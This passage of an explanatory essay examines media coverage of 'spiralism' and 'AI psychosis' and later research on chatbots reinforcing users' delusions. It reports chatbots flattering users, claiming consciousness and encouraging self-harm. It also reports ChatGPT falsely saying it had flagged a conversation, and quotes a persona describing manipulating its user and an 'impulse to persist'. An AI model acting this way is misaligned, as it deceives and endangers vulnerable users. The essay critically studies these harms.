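In the comments on her post, Lopez guessed that there were between about 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases. She had recorded 115 on Reddit and seen many more that she had not recorded. She had looked at only about half of the communities in one directory of such forums. She also knew of similar groups on X, Facebook, Discord and LinkedIn, and assumed that some people never posted. These are good reasons to think the total was well above 115, but she gave no calculation to support a particular figure.

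### Is "parasite" the right word?

Lopez called a persona parasitic if it harmed its user and got the user to spread it. She compared this to biology, where a parasite need not intend anything. One commenter objected that she had described the texts in detail but said little about what the people posting them believed. If they thought they were helping conscious beings in trouble, the commenter argued, their behaviour was "misguided altruism" and they had chosen it, whereas a host does not usually choose its parasite. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as a text that infects people and never mentions that Christians think it is true.

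Another commenter liked the approach for that reason, saying that claims about AI consciousness and rights might spread well whether or not they were true, so it was useful to study the spread by itself. The first commenter replied that a text spreads because people decide to pass it on, and that nobody can predict those decisions without knowing something about what those people believe.

Lopez answered that she had not wanted to psychoanalyse strangers or draw hostile attention to them. She agreed that many acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought that the chatbots had also inflated their sense of their own importance. She thought their consent made no difference, because an ant infected with *Cordyceps*, a fungus that alters its host's behaviour, might be delighted to share the experience and the fungus would still be a parasite. She had tried to write that most instances were harmless,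 but could not honestly say so.

Her reply deals with consent but not really with harm, which her own definition requires. A Reddit account can show that someone has dropped their old interests and posts AI-written poetry all day, but it rarely shows whether they have lost a job or a marriage, or were happier before. Elsewhere in the comments, Lopez accepted that a reader might fairly think she had not demonstrated the harm. "Parasitic" is therefore only a hypothesis about most of these users.

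### Rolling Stone and The Verge

Miles Klee returned to the subject in November 2025 with Rolling Stone's *This Spiral-Obsessed AI 'Cult' Spreads Mystical Delusions Through Chatbots*. Earlier stories had mostly covered people who withdrew from friends and family as they became absorbed in a chatbot. Klee wrote about people who had found each other, often on Reddit and Discord, and were spreading their ideas together.

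Klee also quoted a believer, "David", a frequent poster on Reddit's AI forums whose profile described him as moving between realms and being there to awaken others. David told Klee by email that he had used virtually every AI model on the market and met "companions" in each. He called them "sovereign beings" and denied that they were acting or that prompts had produced them. He called what he saw "exoconsciousness", a consciousness outside biological life but still sacred. Other users had taken titles such as "Flamekeeper" and "Mirrorwalker".

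David's statement partly answers the commenter who had asked what such people believed. He accepted that his companions came from language models but thought code could not fully explain them. He didn't sound confused about what product he was using, and his statement doesn't show whether he was unwell.

Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Klee that every new medium produces ideas that encourage people to pass them on, according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. His explanation does not require the chatbots to want anything. In this case, a user and a chatbot develop a piece of text that recreates the persona when pasted into another chatbot, and the user posts it for others to try. SPZH's *New "religion" centered on faith in AI emerging in the world* reported that Hansen compared this to a chain letter.

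The article also included an early sign of decline. Mindplex's summary of it, *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* (2025), reported that Lopez had seen about half of her accounts go quiet and that some forums had split over spiralism.

By August 2026, The Verge had published its own report, which could cover the period after OpenAI retired GPT-4o that February. Posts about spiralism fell sharply after the retirement, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). About half of the accounts Lopez had first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. If the two figures measure the same thing, most of the accounts that dropped out did so before November 2025, and the users who remained were persistent.

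TechRepublic also described newer evidence about the models. CivAI found that most of the cases it examined had started with GPT-4o, but that users had moved their personas to Gemini, Claude, Grok and others. About 30% of the personas it tracked went on to some kind of project, a much smaller share than Lopez's typical sequence might suggest. Lopez also got spiralist behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so it could not have learned the behaviour from the spiralist posts of 2025. But she had set out to produce it, so the result doesn't show that it would often appear unprompted.

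The believers may have had few readers. Brinsa (2026), citing The Verge in *A Religion With No Church*, reported that many accounts got little or no response to their posts. Some seemed to be writing mainly to get into the training data of future models, a purpose Lopez had also found in many of the manifestos.

### What the summaries lost

Other outlets repeated Lopez's estimate with increasing confidence. TechRepublic put it at about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 and said the number was uncertain. Loupia's *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (2026), on the French site Clubic, said Lopez had recorded that many. Two days later, the Hungarian site Index published Gábor's *Saját vallást alapítottak az AI-chatbotok, tízezer ember hitt a gépnek* (2026), with a headline stating that ten thousand people had believed the machine. Lopez had recorded 115 cases by September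 2025 and estimated the rest.

The dates also changed. The Week wrote that spiralism took off when OpenAI released GPT-4o, about ten months before the rise that Lopez described. Loupia dated its start to 2024 and said in the headline that it was gaining more and more followers, although The Verge had just reported a sharp drop in posts.

Rolling Stone had put the word "cult" in quotation marks. The Week's headline left them out, though the article said further down that spiralism was still niche. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* left them out too. SPZH, an Orthodox Christian news site, called spiralism a new "religion" but kept the qualification that it has no leader or hierarchy. IBTimes UK's *Has AI Just Sparked a New Digital Cult?* referred to Lopez's post as research "published on Less Wrong", which might lead readers to think Less Wrong is a journal. Her post was careful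 amateur fieldwork, and she had written in it that what she was looking at was "still not clear".

### Where r/ArtificialSentience fits in

r/ArtificialSentience would have been an obvious place to look for people like David, but it is surprisingly hard to find in the coverage. Rolling Stone's interviews in May 2025 drew on r/ChatGPT, and 404 Media's moderators ran r/accelerate. Lopez referred only to "AI sentience related subreddits", of which she said there were many. Klee placed David on "Reddit's AI forums". Gizmodo did name a spiralist forum, but it was r/EchoSpiral, whose welcome post it quoted.

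r/ArtificialSentience probably formed part of the setting for Lopez's post, given its subject, and David may have posted there. But there is no clear case of a main report using it to find an interviewee or naming it as the source of a quoted post. Nor does any reply to the coverage from its members or moderators seem to have reached print. The moderators whose views did were r/accelerate's, and they were describing people they had thrown out. A writer who credits r/ArtificialSentience with the early cases, or treats it as the home of spiralism, is guessing.

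### Four ways to use a forum

Reporters used these forums to find interviewees and quotations, hear from moderators and describe a community. Each use supports a different kind of claim.

Reporters can establish the most through interviews, because they can ask for chat logs, speak to relatives and confirm who someone is, but readers usually have to trust that they did. The teacher in Rolling Stone's first article asked for anonymity, and when FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) repeated her story, its readers had no way to check it. Her anonymity was also incomplete, since anyone could look up the thread she had started. It is also easy to overstate how much an article relied on a forum. Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"* relayed a description of the Rolling Stone article as making heavy use of r/ChatGPT, although most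 of Klee's interviewees had no clear link to that forum.

A quoted post proves only that somebody posted those words. It can illustrate a theme, and many similar posts can show that the theme is common on a forum. But by July 2025 a chatbot had written almost every comment on some of the accounts Lopez read. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post in which a persona says that it manipulates its user and feels an "impulse to persist". The user may have believed this, or may have asked for a sinister monologue and enjoyed the result. Lopez considered whether personas' plans for a new civilisation were role-play, but decided they seemed too serious. Tone is not a reliable test, because a chatbot can write a joke or a story in a serious tone. It helps to contact the poster, as Klee did with David, though a chatbot may also have written an emailed reply.

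Moderators see posts that other people never do, including those they delete, so they may notice a change first. They can reliably report how many people they banned and under what rule, but not how many of those people were ill, as r/accelerate's moderators admitted. Moderators may also want their forum to look sensible compared with the people they exclude.

Describing a whole community can show things that individual cases cannot, such as how prompts spread between users and what happens when a forum removes them. But it can also make every member look like the most striking one. r/ArtificialSentience would be especially easy to misrepresent this way, because people also go there to argue that chatbots are not conscious. Publicity can also harm members, some of whom may be unwell, because readers can find a small forum from its name or an account from one distinctive sentence. Lopez left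 out users' specific delusions partly for this reason, but her post included many screenshots of what they and their chatbots had written.

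## Does later evidence support the coverage?

By the end of 2025, reporters had shown that some people became deluded while using a chatbot, but they could not show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Sceptics had been saying since the summer that the press was mistaking coincidence for cause. In 2026, researchers began to publish larger studies.

### Coincidence and moral panic

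More than 100 million people were using ChatGPT every day in 2025. In a group that large, some people will have a first psychotic episode in any given month, and some of them will happen to have just started using ChatGPT. Sceptics who called the coverage a moral panic added that journalists like frightening stories about technology, and that other groups had reasons to encourage such stories, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and therapists worried about losing clients.

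Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, tried to quantify the coincidence. Masley used figures for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to guess that one person in 444 was especially prone to religious delusions. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include about 2.25 million people already prone to such delusions. Masley assumed that 10,000 users thought a chatbot was God, which is fewer than one in 200 of that group. ChatGPT's user numbers had also roughly doubled around April and May 2025, which alone could have doubled the number of deluded users.

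Masley admitted that these were very rough guesses, and based the 10,000 on a newsletter article about "tens of thousands" of believers. The calculation shows only that coincidence could account for thousands of cases. If chatbots had triggered illness in half of those 10,000 people, the totals would look the same. Masley also argued that users have to work hard to get ChatGPT to say anything crazy. Allan Brooks's log is a counterexample, because ChatGPT began flattering him within hours of an ordinary question about pi.

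One sceptic who argued at length in 2025 that the coverage was a moral panic still conceded that sycophancy was a real problem and could draw users away from reality. Coincidence may explain why someone became psychotic soon after starting to use ChatGPT, but not why ChatGPT told a man that he could read secret CIA files with his mind.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI published its own figures on 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". So did 0.01% of messages. Sam Altman had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which gives:

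0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

Futurism reported this total in an article that opened by describing ChatGPT as "driving episodes" of AI psychosis. Michigan Public more carefully described it as the number of people who could be showing these signs. It added that NPR, which produced the story, could not verify OpenAI's percentage.

The total includes people who have been ill for years and can count the same person again the following week, so it does not measure new cases. It doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT either, because it may include someone who writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts whether ChatGPT agrees with them or urges them to see a doctor.

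OpenAI's total isn't surprisingly high. Masley put the number of people with schizophrenia at 24 million, or 0.3% of the world's population. If they used ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, about 2.4 million of them would be weekly users. The total is therefore compatible with ChatGPT having no effect, but also with a large effect, because many people with schizophrenia are not in crisis in a given week or don't mention their symptoms to a chatbot.

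OpenAI warned that its system had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Because such cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people, or most of the total. The system would also have missed some people who were ill. The announcement does not give an error rate.

To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need a comparison group. They could recruit people who had never been psychotic, record how much they used chatbots, and count how many heavy and light users became ill over the next few years. The groups would need to be similar in age, psychiatric history, drug use, sleep and loneliness, since a lonely person who sleeps badly may be more likely to use a chatbot heavily and to become psychotic. Researchers would also need to record chatbot use before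 anyone fell ill, because someone becoming manic may stay up all night talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI could attempt a rougher comparison between the subscribers who got ChatGPT's fuller memory in April 2025 and the free users who got it in June.

None of the main studies published by late 2026 had such a group. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, the existing evidence could suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but could not establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

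OpenAI's announcement is more useful as evidence of how its models behaved. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted only 27% of the time, and the updated version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI had chosen conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the 27% figure is weak evidence of how the model performed in ordinary use. But the low score is consistent with the press reports of ChatGPT handling such conversations badly.

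### Chat logs, written reports and interviews

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples and drew up 28 labels, such as one for a chatbot presenting itself as conscious. They then used Google's Gemini 3 to apply the labels to every message.

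More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% they implied that they themselves were conscious or had feelings. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged them or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted them in 9.9%. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked more.

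On a sample of 560 messages, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was little better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had flagged his conversation for review. Moore and colleagues left out logs that didn't seem to contain delusions, so they cannot say how often this kind of flattery leads to delusions. Someone using ChatGPT to plan a business might get just as much praise and come to no harm. Even so, the logs are good evidence for the coverage's central claim that chatbots encouraged people's delusions over long conversations.

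*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly ten times as many cases but has much less information about each. Its 185 reports came through a form on the website of the Human Line, the support group that Brooks helped to found. The people affected wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs.

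The harms were similar to those in the press. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% mentioned a lost job. Four described a suicide. But nobody verified the reports, and the form, like Futurism's tip line, mostly attracted people with a matching story. The form may also have influenced what they wrote. Belief in a conscious AI was the most common theme in the delusions, but the relatives' version of the form asked directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious or alive.

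In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues noted that this period followed the faulty GPT-4o update and the new memory feature, but that the timing might only reflect the growing use of chatbots. The form opened in August 2025, after months of press coverage, so people were probably also more likely to report recent cases.

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or work on a grand theory. Some had applied for patents or contacted outsiders about their discoveries, and some had lost sleep or money. Rolling Stone, Futurism and The New York Times had described much the same course. However, all nine were looking back on the experience, and they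 could have read many such stories by the time the interviews began in November 2025.

### People with no psychiatric history

The most alarming claim in the coverage was that a chatbot could make a healthy person psychotic. Futurism, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal each described someone with no known history of mental illness or psychosis.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for such people in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes on 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 73 had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and had a relevant mention of AI in their notes. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions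 that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those with harmless use and 29% of those with delusions involving AI. Of the same 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. Most of the first-episode patients had therefore probably been treated for something other than psychosis.

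The researchers also rated the chatbot's role in each case. They thought it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and was the subject of the delusion in six. In only three cases, it seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. Those three cases are the best clinical support for the press's claim about healthy people, but a rater reading a doctor's notes cannot know whether the patient would have become ill anyway.

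Bergson and colleagues suggested that people in the early stages of psychosis might be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history from newly ill patients, and so be more likely to hear about the chatbot. The total of 28 is probably too low, since a chatbot might never come up in an appointment. The researchers' rate of 0.013% is not comparable with OpenAI's figures, although they thought the two agreed. Their rate covers patients seen over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures cover users or messages in a single week.

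*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a 2025 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reported similar results from a reader survey. The blogger asked readers to take the survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. They reported 77 cases of AI psychosis among people close to them. If each reader had about 150 relatives, colleagues and close friends, that was one case per 8,000 people in roughly a year.

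The Astral Codex Ten blogger classified the 60 cases that readers had described clearly and that seemed relevant. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had a major risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas without seeming psychotic. The remaining six, or 10%, had become psychotic, and the reader mentioned no risk factor. From this, the blogger estimated that about one person in 100,000 a year became psychotic in this way. The true number could be lower, because people don't always know about a friend's psychiatric history or drug use. The blogger also didn't ask readers how many friends had become psychotic without using a chatbot.

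The Human Line reports are less helpful on this point because many of them may omit an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. One appeared in 32.4% of all the reports, but in 54.7% of those that people wrote about themselves and only 8.9% of those written by others, whose form didn't ask about diagnoses. Much of Futurism's reporting also relied on relatives, who may not know about an earlier illness or think to mention it.

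### How the evidence leads back to the press

Many of the people in these studies came to researchers through the press or through the Human Line, a support group that grew out of Reddit. Michigan Public reported that the group began after a relative of Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and messaged about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and six of the replies described a death or a hospital stay.

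Brooks then told his story to The New York Times, whose article mentioned the group. A man called James read it while he was still trying to rescue what he thought was a conscious ChatGPT. He recognised himself in the article, joined the group and later became a moderator. The moderators invited researchers and journalists to meet members who wanted to talk.

The Human Line supplied some of Moore and colleagues' chat logs and all the reports used in Morrin and colleagues' paper, which Brisson co-authored. Journalists referred other participants to Moore. Yang and colleagues' interview participants came from an online community of people with similar experiences, according to *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a poster about the interviews. Moore also worked on that study, and he and his colleagues reported that many of the people whose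 logs they had studied also gave interviews. The newspaper stories, logs, reports and interviews may therefore describe some of the same people.

These studies mostly include people who had found a support group or a reporter, so they are poor evidence of who is usually affected. The overlap doesn't make the logs less reliable as records of what a chatbot said.

Other research used press articles as data. Hamilton Morrin's review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* analysed 20 media reports, and a news article about it was headlined *First major study on ‘AI psychosis’ suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*. Futurism, which had published some of the best-known cases, reported that Morrin had found three types of chatbot-driven spiral. The types may be sound, but they describe the cases that journalists chose to publish. Another review, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric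 Risk*, includes an expert's letter and an earlier review in its numbered list of "cases".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a public database of AI incidents. One entry, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns*, states that the harm is "not speculative" and that ChatGPT's outputs directly influenced users. An AI system wrote this text, and a notice on the page says that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry cites "multiple Reddit testimonies" and the Rolling Stone article, which may overlap because Rolling Stone found two of its interviewees through Reddit. Since the entry is based partly on the press coverage, it does not independently confirm that coverage.

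The Vanderbilt records are the best independent evidence, because the researchers found patients through doctors' notes. Østergaard and two colleagues also searched psychiatric notes, in Denmark, and found 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* pointed out that those patients might have got worse without a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) described a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department. In excerpts from his conversations, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode.

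The Astral Codex Ten survey and OpenAI's estimate also used their own data, though nobody outside OpenAI has checked its figures. None of this evidence is fully independent of the press coverage, because patients, doctors and survey respondents had read the news.

### The dispute over the label

Researchers still disagree about whether "AI psychosis" should be a category of its own, and Au Yeung and colleagues set out arguments on both sides. In favour, a recognised name might prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, which would have improved the American and Danish studies of medical records. It could also help researchers agree on what counts as a case, and help regulators record harms the way they record the side effects of medicines. The condition may also be new in one respect, since people have long had delusions about machines, but earlier machines didn't reply and add to the delusions.

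But they warned that a label could create a syndrome out of anecdotes, stigmatise people, and draw attention away from other problems, such as chatbots that worsen eating disorders. It might also change how people understand their own experiences. Recognising himself in an article helped James, but others could mistakenly apply a name they had seen online to a different problem.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubted that the condition was new. They cited a patient, described in 1810, who thought a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment, and they thought beliefs about chatbots could also occur in illnesses that need different treatment. The label "AI psychosis" might also get attached to people who love a chatbot but remain in touch with reality.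 They thought "AI-induced psychosis" was no better, and at worst like speaking of "job loss psychosis".

They also argued that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, there would probably be far more cases. This argument is weaker. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users had such a reaction, there would be 8,000 cases, which could still be hard to see in national statistics.

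The evidence on whether chatbots help to create delusions is mixed. In Moore and colleagues' logs, chatbots clearly contributed to some of the ideas. Bergson and colleagues had a "coauthor" category for harmful stories that a patient and a chatbot developed together, but put nobody in it. That may be because doctors' notes contain so little of the conversations.

Nielsen and Osler accepted that a provocative term could be politically useful because it pressures AI companies to take responsibility for their products. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco prefer "AI-associated psychosis". In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, one of them called the relationship between chatbot use and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem. The article describes a new study with Stanford University intended to help resolve it.

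Headlines can avoid most of these difficulties by describing what happened. "ChatGPT-induced" in the OECD title and "sent them spiraling" in The New York Times both assert a cause that no study has established. Putting the label in quotation marks doesn't help if the text beside it makes the same claim. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) uses quotation marks in its headline, but its summary refers to "AI-induced psychological harm". The claim that chatbots can encourage delusions is better supported because the logs show it happening. A reporter who has one person's log can state in the headline what the chatbot told that person.
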